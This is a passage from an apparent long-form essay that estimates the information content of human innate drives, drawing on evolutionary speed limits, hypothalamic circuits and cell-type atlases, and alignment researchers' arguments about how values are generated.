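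The mistake, according to a summary on LessWrong, was to assume that each death removes only one mutation. Individuals with more harmful mutations tend to be the ones who die, so one death can remove many. In a genome with G functional positions, mutation adds about Gμ errors per generation. If matings are random and errors are common, the number of errors varies between individuals by about √G, and removing the half of the population with the most errors lowers the average by roughly that amount. The two processes balance when Gμ is about √G, so G is about 1/μ².

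This depends on sexual reproduction. Each child of two parents gets a random selection of their mutations, so some children get far more than others, and selection can remove those with the most. A clone inherits every mutation its parent had. Another commenter changed the program to asexual reproduction, and at mutation rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 it maintained 6, 12 to 13, and 27 bits, close to the 7, 14 and 28 given by ln 2/μ. Yudkowsky's rule is therefore about right for organisms that clone themselves. At the human mutation rate, 1/μ² is 10^16, about three million times the number of bases in the genome, so it would not be a constraint.

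### Worden against MacKay

Yudkowsky's speed limit came from a 1995 paper by Robert Worden, who claimed that it also covered sexual reproduction. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates and defends the argument. He measures the information that a species expresses in its bodies and behaviour by comparing populations. If half of one population has blue eyes and half has brown, while everyone in a second population has blue, the second has one more bit. Halving the spread of body weights around the average also adds a bit. If couples have N children on average, Worden's limit on the long-term gain is about log2(N/2) bits per generation. All evolving traits share this limit, so a single organ usually gains a small fraction of a bit per generation.

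In 1999 the physicist David MacKay got a very different answer. In his model, each of a genome's G bits is either good or bad, an individual's fitness is the number of good ones, and the fitter half of the children survive. With mutation alone, the population gains about one bit per generation. With recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in each child, it gains about √G bits, for the same reason that Dai's simulation did so well. A genome of 10^8 bits would gain about 10,000 bits per generation.

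One of Worden's two objections is that MacKay never properly defines information and simply counts good bits, which only an observer who already knew the answer could do. The count does exaggerate the early gains. Suppose a genome of 10^8 bits starts at random. One round of selection adds about 4,000 good bits, which raises each bit's probability of being good from 50% to only 50.004%. By Shannon's measure, the whole genome gains about half a bit. But the information grows with the square of this shift in probability. After 100 generations in MacKay's model, the genome has 400,000 extra good bits and about 4,600 bits of information, an average of 46 per generation. Measuring information strictly therefore doesn't bring MacKay's rate down to Worden's.

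Worden also objects that fitness isn't additive. A protein works only if it folds correctly, which depends on its whole sequence. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, and a brain circuit needs the right types of cell to connect to one another and not to others. Fitness is then more like a product, which is zero if any term is zero. His example is a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and improves fitness by 20%. Only one individual in 10^12 would have it by chance, so it has to evolve in steps, say ten steps of 4 bits, each improving fitness by 2%. A variant that starts in one individual in 16 and has a 2% advantage takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten steps therefore take about 1,300 generations, which is about 0.03 bits per generation.

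This is convincing for a new organ whose parts are useless separately. But evolution in the example is slow because each step has to wait for the one before. If ten improvements are useful independently, they can spread at the same time in different families, and recombination will bring them together. Many traits do seem to work like this. Genome-wide association studies, which look for links between traits and common genetic variants, typically find that a trait depends on many variants with small effects. These effects don't have to be additive, since small multiplicative effects combine in almost exactly the same way. Cohen and Kessler's *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* also found large gains in a model of bacteria that take up DNA from their surroundings, but it too assumed additive fitness, so it doesn't show how common additive fitness is.

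For innate drives, the answer probably depends on the kind of change. A new connection between two groups of brain cells is like Worden's sense organ, but a slight increase in how much people enjoy company could come from hundreds of genetic variants at once.

### Measuring what selection adds

A more general treatment needs a definition of information that works for both kinds of change. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, supply one by comparing evolution with selection to evolution without it. Imagine running the same stretch of evolution many times. Without selection, the outcome u, such as a particular DNA sequence, turns up with probability φ(u). With selection, it turns up with probability ψ(u). The information in bits is

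D(U) = Σ ψ(u) log2(ψ(u)/φ(u)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. If selection makes no difference, D is zero. If it fixes n bases of a long sequence and leaves the rest to chance, D is 2n bits. If it only makes a base somewhat more likely to be a G, that base contributes a fraction of a bit.

One can apply the definition to the frequencies of all the genotypes in a population (X), to the genome of one individual (G), or to an observable trait (Z), and the three are always in the order

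D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z).

Selection can affect a trait only through the genomes that produce it, and it can make a genome more likely only by favouring populations in which that genome is common. Innate drives are traits, so by the inequality, selection cannot have specified more information about them than about the genome. This holds even if nobody knows how the genome produces those drives.

D is not an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of innate drives, however, because it excludes information that arose by chance. If chance settled which of two equally useful smells people find disgusting, selection supplied none of that information, but a full description of human drives would still have to specify the smell. Aaronson made a similar point about a program in which most of the code appears at random and a programmer makes at most K corrections. The finished program may depend on far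 more than K bits. A limit on selection can therefore bound how finely evolution could have tuned our drives, but not the length of their full description.

Hledík and colleagues define the cost of selection, C, as the population average of ŵ·log2(ŵ), where ŵ is an individual's expected number of offspring divided by the population's average. If everyone can expect equally many offspring, C is zero. If half the population can expect equally many and the other half none, C is 1 bit, which is the amount of selection that Yudkowsky assumed for mammals. Hledík and colleagues prove that a sexual population of N individuals can gain at most 2N·C bits per generation, which is 2N times what Kimura and Worden allowed.

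The extra factor comes from chance. Suppose one individual in a population of N has a useful mutation. By luck alone, the mutation has a 1/N chance of eventually spreading to everyone. To make that certain, selection would have to let only this individual reproduce, which would take log2(N) bits of selection and add log2(N) bits of information. Kimura and Worden found the same rate, one bit of information per bit of selection, in models without chance. A slight advantage only improves the mutation's odds and leaves most of the spreading to luck, and this weaker selection can add up to N bits of information per bit of selection. *Genetic information and biological optimization* (Hledík, 2024) shows that random drift can break Worden's limit.

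### The limit with human numbers

The amount of information selection can maintain against mutation matters more for the size of the genome. Hledík and colleagues have no general bound on this amount, but they work out two extreme cases for a position with two variants, one better than the other.

Under strong selection, the better variant is nearly always present, so the position holds about 1 bit. A harmful mutation appears somewhere in the population with probability Nμ per generation, and removing it has a cost of 1/(N ln 2) bits. The average cost is therefore μ/ln 2, and selection maintains ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost. Under weak selection, where the advantage s of the better variant is much smaller than 1/N, the position holds only about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits, but the cost is even smaller, at Nμs²/(2 ln 2), so selection maintains N/μ bits per unit of cost.

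Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 positions each, free recombination, and a 1% advantage for every good variant. Each position held only 0.088 bits, but together they held 88 bits, at a selection cost of 0.0012. Strong selection at the same cost would have maintained fewer than 2 bits.

The weak-selection formula also explains Dai's result. In full it is N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)), which approaches 1/(4μ²) when Nμ is large, as it was in Dai's runs. *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins 2008) had already found the inverse-square law with a thought experiment. An imprisoned geneticist can communicate only by breeding fruit flies and releasing them, and a colleague outside catches one and reads its genome. The capacity of this channel is the most information that selection can put into a genome. With sexual reproduction and very long genomes, it is proportional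 to 1/μ², because the message can be spread thinly over many positions, as in an error-correcting code. But this holds only if the population is larger than about 1/(4μ). For humans that is 25 million breeding individuals, and the usual estimate of our effective population over our evolutionary past is about 10,000. In smaller populations, chance removes much of the variation that selection needs, and the limit falls to N/μ.

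The table applies each formula to a mutation rate of 10^-8, an effective population of 10,000 and a selection cost of 1 bit per generation. The three rows just before the storage limit are extrapolations from simple models, which have one copy of each gene and ignore linkage between neighbouring positions.

| Limit | Bits | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, one mutation per death | 2×10^8 | 25 MB |
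| Strong selection, ln 2/μ | 6.9×10^7 | 8.7 MB |
| Weak selection, N/μ | 10^12 | 125 GB |
| Very large population, 1/(4μ²) | 2.5×10^15 | 310 TB |
| Storage, one copy of the genome | 6.2×10^9 | 775 MB |

Yudkowsky's figure is 2/ln 2, or 2.9, times the figure for strong selection, partly because he counts 2 bits per base while the model has only two variants per position. His figure was therefore reasonable for a genome in which selection keeps every functional base nearly fixed. The figure for weak selection is 160 times what the genome can store, so in that case the genome's size would set the limit rather than selection.

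Real genomes are somewhere in between. Some positions are under strong selection, and neighbouring ones tend to be inherited together, so they are harder to select separately. Hledík and colleagues say that claims about any real organism would need more work. Shadrin and Parkhomchuk (2014), in *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity*, argue that all genomes hold close to the most information they can maintain. This would explain why, within broad groups of organisms, the number of mutations per genome per generation stays about the same while genome sizes vary enormously. But their model leaves out recombination, which raises the limit for sexual species. Watkins found that without sex the capacity is only of the order of log N/μ, so the idea is more plausible for bacteria than for people.

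So 25 MB is no longer a usable upper bound. The argument for it fails for sexual species, its author has withdrawn it, and the conserved part of the genome is larger than 25 MB. The genome could still contain less than 25 MB of information, since many functional bases hold less than 2 bits, but we can't infer this from the mutation rate.

Because of weak selection, 80 MB may also not be a ceiling. DNA that shows no detectable conservation may still hold information at low density. If each of the remaining 2.8 billion bases held as much as the positions in the simulation, they would add about 30 MB. That is probably a large overestimate, because much of this DNA seems to be under no selection, but we can't rule out a smaller contribution. The only strict limit on the total is the genome's storage capacity of 775 MB.

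### What could have changed since the chimpanzees

Worden's limit may still be a fair guide to new brain circuits, where his objection to additive fitness is strongest. He estimates that animals with brains have existed for about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, the total would be 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB. He offers this as a rough upper limit on the information in the design of any animal brain.

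The human and chimpanzee lines separated at least five million years ago. At 25 years per generation, five million years is 200,000 generations, which allows 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, for changes to the whole body. A tenth of that for the brain is 2.5 kilobytes, and changes to innate drives would have to share it with language, memory and everything else. Worden himself considers only the last two million years, when the brain grew fastest, and concludes that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates. (He counts 10,000 generations in that time, which must be a slip for something nearer 80,000.)

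The general bound is much looser. With an effective population of 10,000 and a selection cost of 0.03 bits, it allows 600 bits per generation, or 15 MB over the same period for the whole body. Hledík and colleagues think real populations are unlikely to have come close to this rate, because some selection is strong and changing conditions can undo earlier gains.

On Worden's measure, halving the variation in the strength of a drive takes one bit, so even 2.5 kilobytes (20,000 bits) could cover 2,000 adjustments of ten bits each. Evolution can also bring back old structures with little new information. Worden's example is a mole that still has the genes for eyes but has a switch that stops the eyes from growing. Its descendants could regain their sight in a few generations, much faster than the limit allows for anything new. Similarly, a drive that seems peculiar to humans may be an older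 one that selection strengthened or connected to a new trigger. If Worden's figures are roughly right, changes since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees make up about 0.2% of the information that selection has put into the human brain.

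## How large are the brain circuits that produce innate drives?

The limits from the genome and from natural selection apply to the whole body, or at best the whole brain, and much of both has little to do with what people want. A more direct approach is to estimate how long a description of the circuits that produce innate drives would be. Byrnes has made such an estimate, which relies on his view that these circuits occupy a small part of the brain and that the genome contains hardly any specific instructions for the rest.

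### Learning and steering

Byrnes (2026), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. Its billions or trillions of adjustable parameters, probably synapse strengths, start out random. Its outputs are useless at first but improve with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies what its circuits do, so it doesn't learn from scratch.

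Some of those circuits send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. According to Byrnes, these signals are the main reason a squirrel's cortex and a human's cortex learn such different things, although their learning algorithms are roughly similar. For example, a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, and a human's might reward gaining status.

The division matters for counting bits because random starting values need no description. If Byrnes is right, the genome has to specify the steering subsystem, the learning algorithms and some settings for them, but not what the learning subsystem will contain. Making the learning subsystem bigger also takes very little information. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, note that the human cortex grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about six million years, mostly because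 the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more. Similarly, a programmer can enlarge an artificial neural network by changing one number.

Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to "business logic", the parts of a program that carry out specific requirements of the outside world. He invents an example of tax software that attaches two particular forms to every return from California or Texas, and another form if the ledger shows $500,000 or more. No general principle implies these rules, so somebody has to write each one out. The brain's equivalents include getting goosebumps when cold. Mice also seem to have a circuit that makes them run away when a dark shape expands in the upper part of their field of view, because the shape is often a bird. An animal could learn some of these rules from experience, but not the ones it needs at birth or must not break even once.

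### The hunger neurons and the pseudocode estimate

Byrnes's most detailed example is a group of neurons in the arcuate nucleus, a region at the base of the hypothalamus. They release GABA, an ordinary inhibitory transmitter, and two neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids that neurons use as signals), NPY and AgRP. Stimulating these neurons makes the animal eat more.

AgRP neurons respond to hormones that signal the body's energy supply. They can detect these hormones in the blood because the blood-brain barrier is different in the arcuate nucleus, where the neurons are located. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) reports that human AgRP neurons have active genes for receptors for growth hormone and for ghrelin, which the stomach releases when it is empty. Unlike the same neurons in mice, they also have a very active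 gene for a receptor for angiotensin, a hormone involved in blood pressure and thirst. AgRP neurons belong to a pathway that senses body fat through another hormone, leptin. Genetic faults in this pathway cause severe obesity in people, mice and many other vertebrates.

When an animal is undernourished, the circuit produces a feeling of hunger and starts to reward the cortex for getting food. It also reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. This makes evolutionary sense, because a starving animal should put off having young and keep looking for food despite a minor injury. In Byrnes's pseudocode, each of these effects takes about a line, and the inputs and the hormone weights each take a few more. The circuit does more than a simple thermostat, which compares one signal with a set point. *Re SMTM*, another of Byrnes's essays, uses these neurons to argue that feedback in the brain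 is broader than this textbook loop.

The human hypothalamus occupies about 4 cubic centimetres, or 0.3% of the brain, and contains dozens or perhaps hundreds of groups like this one. Byrnes's "low-confidence" guess is that reasonably comprehensive pseudocode for the whole hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines. He is partly influenced by the small number of human genes, which sets only a loose limit.

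At 40 characters a line, 3,000 lines of code take up 120 kilobytes. Source code is repetitive, and if an ordinary compression program reduces it to a quarter of its size, the result is 30 kilobytes, or 240,000 bits. On the same assumptions, 2,000 lines would compress to 20 kilobytes and 6,000 lines to 60 kilobytes.

The guess is consistent with the hunger example. Tadross and colleagues sorted the neurons of the human hypothalamus into 413 types, so 3,000 lines of pseudocode would allow about seven per type. The rules for the hunger neurons need about seven lines, not counting any numbers. But researchers have studied these neurons unusually closely because of their presumed link to obesity, and nobody knows whether they are typical. If the average type needed 25 lines, the pseudocode would be about 10,000 lines long, or 100 kilobytes after compression.

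### Counting connections

Byrnes also cites a wiring study, which allows a count that doesn't rely on guessing the number of lines of code. *Macroscale intrinsic network architecture of the hypothalamus* (Hahn et al., 2019) collects published results on nerve fibres that run from one region of the rat hypothalamus to another. It maps 65 regions on each side of the brain. Each of the 130 regions could send fibres to any of the other 129, so there are 16,770 possible connections, and the evidence indicates that 7,982 of them exist.

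A yes-or-no map of these connections needs one bit for each possible connection. Compression hardly helps, because 47.6% of the possible connections exist, which makes each entry almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. At 0.998 bits per entry, the map takes about 16,700 bits, or 2 kilobytes. *The network architecture of rat intrinsic interbrain (diencephalic) macroconnections* (Swanson, Sporns and Hahn, 2019) found no reports of significant differences between left and right and treated the two sides as identical, so half of the map is redundant and one side takes about 1 kilobyte.

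This is far less than the 30 kilobytes for the compressed pseudocode, but the map leaves out most of what the pseudocode describes. Swanson and colleagues grade the strength of each connection on a seven-step scale from very weak to very strong. With those grades and a further bit for whether each connection excites or inhibits its target, one side of the hypothalamus still takes less than 3 kilobytes. That extra bit matters to how the network operates. Hahn and colleagues found that the most central regions tend to have more of a marker for inhibitory neurons. In USC Dornsife's *Neurobiologists help untangle the brain's life-support network*, Hahn compares the hypothalamus to water behind a dam, ready to flow when the gates open.

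A more serious problem is that the map doesn't show what is inside each region. The arcuate nucleus contains at least a dozen groups of neurons with different jobs. One group releases NPY and AgRP, which make animals eat, and another releases α-MSH, which stops them. Others help to control growth and reproduction. The map shows all of these as a single region, so it can't distinguish even hunger from fullness. Other regions are just as mixed. *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types* (Li, Butler and colleagues, 2026) identified one type of neuron in the paraventricular nucleus that makes animals feel full. Silencing it made them gain weight.

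The map also omits neuropeptides. A neuron can release these from any part of its surface, and they can drift to cells with which it has no synapse and last for minutes, whereas ordinary transmitters cross a synapse and are gone within milliseconds. Gareth Leng, author of a book on the hypothalamus, argues that hunger, love and aggression depend less on how its neurons connect than on which cells have receptors for neuropeptides. Chen and Macosko report that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have receptors for GLP-1, the peptide that some weight-loss drugs mimic.

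The map also has no information about timing. When a rat suckles her young, her oxytocin neurons fire together in bursts every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of hormone that makes milk flow. It took researchers decades to work out how a noisy, loosely connected group of cells produces these bursts. Byrnes regards the mechanism as an implementation detail, and his pseudocode would need only a line specifying a pulse every few minutes. This is reasonable for describing drives, since an animal whose neurons kept time in a different way would behave the same. It is also one reason why a few thousand lines could be enough for an organ that looks so complicated under a microscope.

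Connections to other parts of the brain are also left out. Swanson, Hahn and Sporns (2024), in *Neural network architecture of a mammalian brain*, estimate that the whole rat brain has about 76,940 of the 623,310 possible connections between its 790 regions. Because only 12% of the possible connections exist, a map of which ones do takes 0.54 bits per entry, or about 42 kilobytes in total. If the two sides of the brain are identical, it takes 21 kilobytes. Most of this information would not be about drives, because the map includes the cortex and the cerebellum.

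The size of a wiring map is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the size of innate drives. Nobody could reconstruct the drives from the map, and some connections may make no difference to what an animal wants.

### Counting cell types

Biologists can now measure which genes are active in large numbers of individual cells and group cells with similar activity into types. Atlases of the mouse brain have identified thousands of types in total. Chen and Macosko point out that the greatest diversity is in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and other deep regions, not in the cortex or cerebellum, where most of the neurons are. Many biologists had expected to find the greatest variety of neurons in the cortex, and one thought it might have as many as 1,000 types.

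They explain this with Byrnes's two subsystems and propose a different scaling law for each. Both are power laws, in which the number of cell types in a region is proportional to N^b, where N is the number of neurons. In the learning subsystem the exponent b is less than 1, so types increase more slowly than neurons. In the steering subsystem it is greater than 1, so larger regions have more types per neuron. To illustrate, if one region has 100 times as many neurons as another, it will have 10 times as many types if b is 0.5 and about 250 times as many if b is 1.2. (Growth faster than the number of neurons has to stop somewhere, because a region can't have more types than neurons.)

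According to Chen and Macosko, the learning subsystem gains capacity by repeating a few standard units, whereas the steering subsystem has hundreds of small circuits, each made for a particular problem. They describe the steering subsystem as a high-dimensional reward function and contrast it with AlphaZero, which learned chess from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An animal can fail in many more ways than a chess player, so it needs many separate aversions and pleasures.

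Experiments support linking particular drives to particular cells. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells in the steering subsystem can cause thirst, itching, nausea or a need for air, and in one case something like the experience of social isolation. Electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. These cases suggest that the steering subsystem is also involved in motives people consider higher than hunger.

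But we shouldn't treat the scaling laws as independent confirmation of Byrnes's theory, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the subsystem concept and thank him for help with the writing. The atlases are independent, but the diversity they show has other possible explanations. Some differences in gene activity may only be traces of where in the embryo a neuron came from. Some of the diversity may also serve functions other than reward. Chen and Macosko's main example of a complicated innate circuit is swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles in the head and adjusts to breathing and to the contents of the mouth and stomach. Swallowing needs a lot of specialised hardware, but it isn't a human value.

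The best count of cell types in the human hypothalamus comes from Tadross and colleagues, who analysed 433,369 cells from 11 donors. They found 452 types at the finest level of detail, 413 of them neurons. The total depends on how finely the cells are divided. The same cells form 4, 13, 52, 156 or 452 groups at five successive levels, which the team chose to suit further comparisons, according to *From identity to function*, a later review by members of the team. The total also depends on how many cells are sampled. The human hunger neurons form a single type that corresponds to five types in mice, but the mouse atlas had 5,244 of these cells and the human one only 373. Many types in the steering subsystem are rare, so larger samples may well reveal more.

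A description of the mouse hypothalamus would not fully substitute for a description of the human one. Of the 413 human cell types, 131 have no counterpart in the mouse atlas. This is partly because the two atlases don't cover exactly the same tissue, but even in the regions that both sampled well, 30 of 91 human types have no match.

We can use the 413 types to make a finer wiring map. There are 413 × 412, or 170,156, possible connections from one type to another. If each connection is either absent or has one of seven strengths, it takes 3 bits to record, and the whole table takes 64 kilobytes. The brain also uses more than a hundred neuropeptides. Listing which of a hundred peptides each type releases and which it responds to takes another 10 kilobytes. The total of 74 kilobytes is between the compressed and uncompressed sizes of the pseudocode. The agreement is partly luck. The table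 ignores timing, and it almost certainly uses more bits than necessary because it treats all eight possibilities for each connection as equally likely.

### Which counts measure description length

The size of a circuit is a poor guide to the length of its description. Doubling the number of neurons of an existing type adds about one bit to the description, whereas adding a new type with its own inputs and outputs may take a hundred or more. The number of neurons indicates how much computing a region can do and how reliably, but not how many rules it follows.

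The number of dopamine neurons is even less informative. People have around half a million of them in the midbrain, and they carry training signals to much of the learning subsystem. Their number affects how widely a signal spreads, but a very simple rule could control all of them, just as AlphaZero's game result of +1 or −1 can adjust every parameter in a large network. The number of kinds of dopamine neuron is more useful because each kind can carry a different signal. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, and each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the fly's learning centre. But this counts only the outputs, and most of the bits are in the rules that determine when each output is active.

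The number of cell types tracks description length, at least roughly, because the genome has to specify how each type differs from the others. Converting that number into bits requires knowing how many bits it takes to describe each type, which nobody has measured. Lines of code are the closest measure to description length, but nobody has written the code.

| Description | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
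| Pseudocode for the human hypothalamus | 3,000 lines of 40 characters | 120 kilobytes, or 30 compressed |
| Wiring of the rat hypothalamus | 130 regions, yes or no | 2 kilobytes |
| Wiring of the rat hypothalamus, one side | as above, with strengths and signs | under 3 kilobytes |
| Wiring of the whole rat brain | 790 regions, yes or no | 42 kilobytes |
| Connections between human hypothalamic neuron types | 413 types, 3 bits per possible connection | 64 kilobytes |
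| Neuropeptides in those types | 100 peptides, released or detected | 10 kilobytes |

### Why the circuits may be larger

Byrnes's estimate of a few thousand lines of pseudocode covers only the hypothalamus, and he puts some of the brain's business logic in the brainstem. Together the two regions make up about 4% of the brain's volume, some 13 times as much as the hypothalamus alone. If the pseudocode grew in proportion to volume, it would be about 40,000 lines long, or 400 kilobytes after compression. Volume is a bad measure, as we have seen, and much of the brainstem consists of fibres passing through to other regions. But the brainstem's neurons are very diverse, so the hypothalamus may account for a minority of the rules.

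According to *Asterisk*, Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem may send hundreds to thousands of different training signals to the rest of the brain. If it sends a thousand, 3,000 lines would leave an average of three lines to cover each signal and everything that triggers it. Three lines are enough for goosebumps but probably not for jealousy, which also suggests that 3,000 lines is too few.

A line of pseudocode about faces also relies on the reader to know what a face looks like. The visual cortex learns from scratch, so the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will respond to faces, and the steering subsystem can't get this knowledge from them. Byrnes argues that this is why the brain has a second visual system, the superior colliculus in the brainstem, and separate innate processing for taste and smell. The genome has to specify the detectors in these systems.

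A crude detector could be a pattern of 20 by 20 points with 4 bits per point, which takes 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. But people seem to have innate responses to snakes, heights, screams, healthy food, attractive landscapes and potential mates, and some of these would need many patterns. A thousand patterns would take 200 kilobytes, more than the uncompressed pseudocode for the whole hypothalamus. Adding the 400 kilobytes for the larger pseudocode gives 600 kilobytes, about half of the 1.25 MB that Worden allows for the design of an entire brain. So even a much more complicated steering subsystem would fit within the evolutionary limits.

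Learning can also make a reward more elaborate without adding to the innate rules. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it, and their dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. A program that calculated this reward without learning would have to contain the older bird's entire song, but the genome doesn't have to. It may only need to specify an instinct to copy older birds and a rule about when to stop practising.

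Byrnes's claim that the learning subsystem contains essentially no business logic is harder to check. Chen and Macosko accept that cortical areas differ somewhat in their mix of cells and in some molecular features, and interpret these differences as settings that suit each area to a particular kind of input. If some of these differences also influence what people find attractive or repellent, a count that covers only the hypothalamus and brainstem will leave them out.

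The estimate is least certain for social instincts, such as sympathy, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness. Byrnes believes that these instincts underlie the desire to act ethically, so they are probably the innate drives that matter most for specifying human values. Nobody knows how the brain implements them, and Byrnes acknowledges that the circuits may be "a frightfully complicated mess". The hunger neurons are some of the best-understood cells in the hypothalamus, and an estimate extrapolated from them may be much too low for a drive such as guilt.

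## How much do learned values add to innate drives?

Estimates of the information in the brain circuits that produce innate drives run from about 30 to 600 kilobytes. A description of that length might cover hunger, pain and the wish for company, but would not include football, debt or God, which people learn to care about. How much this learning adds depends on how experience combines with innate drives and on how much a person can learn in a lifetime.

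### Values and their generators

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, separates human values from what he calls the generators of human values, the machinery that produces values from data about the world. Whatever part of this machinery a child can't learn has to come from the genome, which is small. He concludes that the generators are no more complex than tens or hundreds of fuzzy face detectors, circuits that respond to anything roughly face-shaped. He says this doesn't contradict the complexity of value thesis, because the thesis is about the values, and simple generators can produce complicated values from complicated data.

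Kolmogorov complexity makes the distinction precise. Let G be one person's generators, E everything that has happened to that person (including chance events in the growth of the brain), and V the resulting values. If a program can work out V from G and E, then

K(V|E) ≤ K(G) + c, but K(V) ≤ K(G) + K(E) + c.

If a reader already has the experience, small generators mean a short description of the values. Without the experience, the size of the generators barely limits the length of that description, because E is enormous. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes. A short reward function therefore doesn't imply simple values. For example, an instinct to adopt the customs of respected elders might take one line of pseudocode, while describing the customs could take a book.

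If a crude pattern detector takes 200 bytes, ten to a thousand of them would take 2 to 200 kilobytes, which is close to the estimates from brain circuits. The size of the genome alone doesn't imply a number this small, because about 80 MB of functional DNA has room for 400,000 such detectors. Wentworth's figure also depends on the assumption that nearly all of this DNA does something else, which is probably true.

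Wentworth suggests that if we could identify the generators of human values, an AI given the sort of data people grow up with should arrive at those values, within the ordinary variation between people from similar backgrounds. One critic questions defining the generators so narrowly around genes. People in the Stone Age had nearly the same genes as people today but different values, so a perfect description of the generators would fit both populations equally well and omit whatever distinguishes them. The critic also doubts that an AI could raise "virtual value-children" from a list of genes and know that it had left out nothing important.

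Wentworth's proposal allows for this because it includes the data as well as the generators. But somebody then has to decide whether to raise the AI on the experience of, say, a medieval village or a modern city. That is a question about values, and the generators don't determine the answer.

### Can the genome refer to a learned concept?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has a separate reason for thinking that the innate part is simple. Programmers who want an AI to value trees can't write code in advance that checks whether it is thinking about trees, because they don't know which parameters will hold the concept it learns during training or how they will represent it. Turner argues that the genome has the same problem with the brain. Everyone acquires a concept of death, but the neurons that represent it probably aren't in a predictable place, so the genome can't specify a circuit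 that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. He says the same of thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner and someone else's higher status.

Nerve fibres from the eye follow a predictable route, so the senses don't pose this problem. Turner therefore accepts innate detectors of the kind Byrnes describes.

Turner considers whether concepts might form in the same relative positions in every brain, which would let the genome specify where to find them. His counterexample is people born blind, whose brains develop very different functional areas. If a circuit depended on the concept of a person being where it is in sighted people, it would miss that concept in people born blind, and they would lack any concern for others that relied on the circuit. He put the chance that the genome has access to several mental events of this kind at 4%, then 8%, and later 3%.

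The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that the argument proves too much. The genome has no access to a finished spine or retina either, yet it builds both. Natural selection keeps the variants that work, so the genome doesn't need to find anything. This is true, and Turner agrees that evolution can favour people who avoid dying or who care more about their own group, but he is asking what the favoured genes do while a brain is growing. Babies are born with a blink reflex, but not with a fear of death in the abstract or a desire for dollar bills, so those must develop through a lot of interaction with the world.

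Other critics describe ways around the problem. One points out that animals controlled their energy, temperature and reproduction long before they had a cortex. Evolution could connect the newer learning system to these older control systems, and so to variables such as hunger, without having to find anything inside what the brain had learned. Another proposes that an innate circuit need only be roughly right, and only for a short time. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. This rule picks the right target while the gosling learns a detailed concept of its mother, which then takes over. The rule fails when the first moving thing is a person, as Konrad Lorenz showed.

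The critics' solutions also require little information. For example, a rule for following large moving objects takes far fewer bits than a description of a goose. So the dispute affects which adult concerns have an innate starting point more than it affects the total size of the innate part. Turner's argument doesn't give a number for that size, since a genome could in principle encode a million sensory triggers without referring to any learned concept.

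### Why motivation may need innate concepts

In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* (2005), Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett argue for a larger innate part. They begin with David Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". A mother sees her infant as something to care for, a predator sees it as a meal and a parasite sees it as a home. Its physical properties are the same in each case, so the difference must come from the animals' brains. Tooby and colleagues argue that general-purpose learning from the senses could not supply this difference, so some core set of values has to be innate. They think the only sensible debate is about how large that set is.

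They find a minimum by asking whether one set of criteria could produce good choices in two areas of life. Someone who chose food for its kindness, or friends for their flavour and calories, would do badly, so food and friendship need separate criteria. They list more than a dozen such areas, including parenting, incest avoidance, disease, predators and being observed, and say there are scores more. Food choice alone depends on salt, sweet, bitter, sour and savoury tastes, the smell of decay, previous illness, the stage of a pregnancy and many other factors.

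They then argue that an animal can't value something unless its brain can recognize it. A fear of snakes needs a detector for snake-like shapes and movements, a measure of how far away the snake is, and a rule for how bad each distance is. The brain must also be able to weigh the result against other goods, or a parent couldn't decide to approach a python to rescue a child. They regard this as a skeletal innate concept of a snake. In their account, if children learned their fears only from local dangers, American city children should be afraid of cars, stoves and stairs. These fears are rare, whereas fears of snakes, spiders and the dark are common.

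Much of this is compatible with Turner's argument, because snakes have a recognisable look. Tooby and colleagues also expect the innate part to be what they call a minimal sufficient specification, the simplest cue that reliably picks out the right thing. In principle, sexual attraction could start from one cue that distinguishes males from females and one setting for which sex to prefer, though they think the real criteria are more complicated. The rich adult concept then develops around the cue. The two views conflict over drives such as jealousy. Tooby and colleagues hold that jealousy needs an innate category of sexual rival. Rivals have no fixed appearance, so they are the sort of thing Turner thinks the genome can't detect. Nobody has identified the circuits for jealousy, so the question remains open.

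By a rough count, the disagreement matters little for the number of bits. With 100 areas and 50 innate criteria in each, there would be 5,000 criteria. If each is a cue that takes 50 bits to specify, the total is 31 KB. If each needs a 200-byte detector, the total is 1 MB. The second figure is larger than the upper estimate for the brain circuits, but what Tooby and colleagues call "massive nativism" would still take up little more than 1% of the functional genome.

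### What heritability measures

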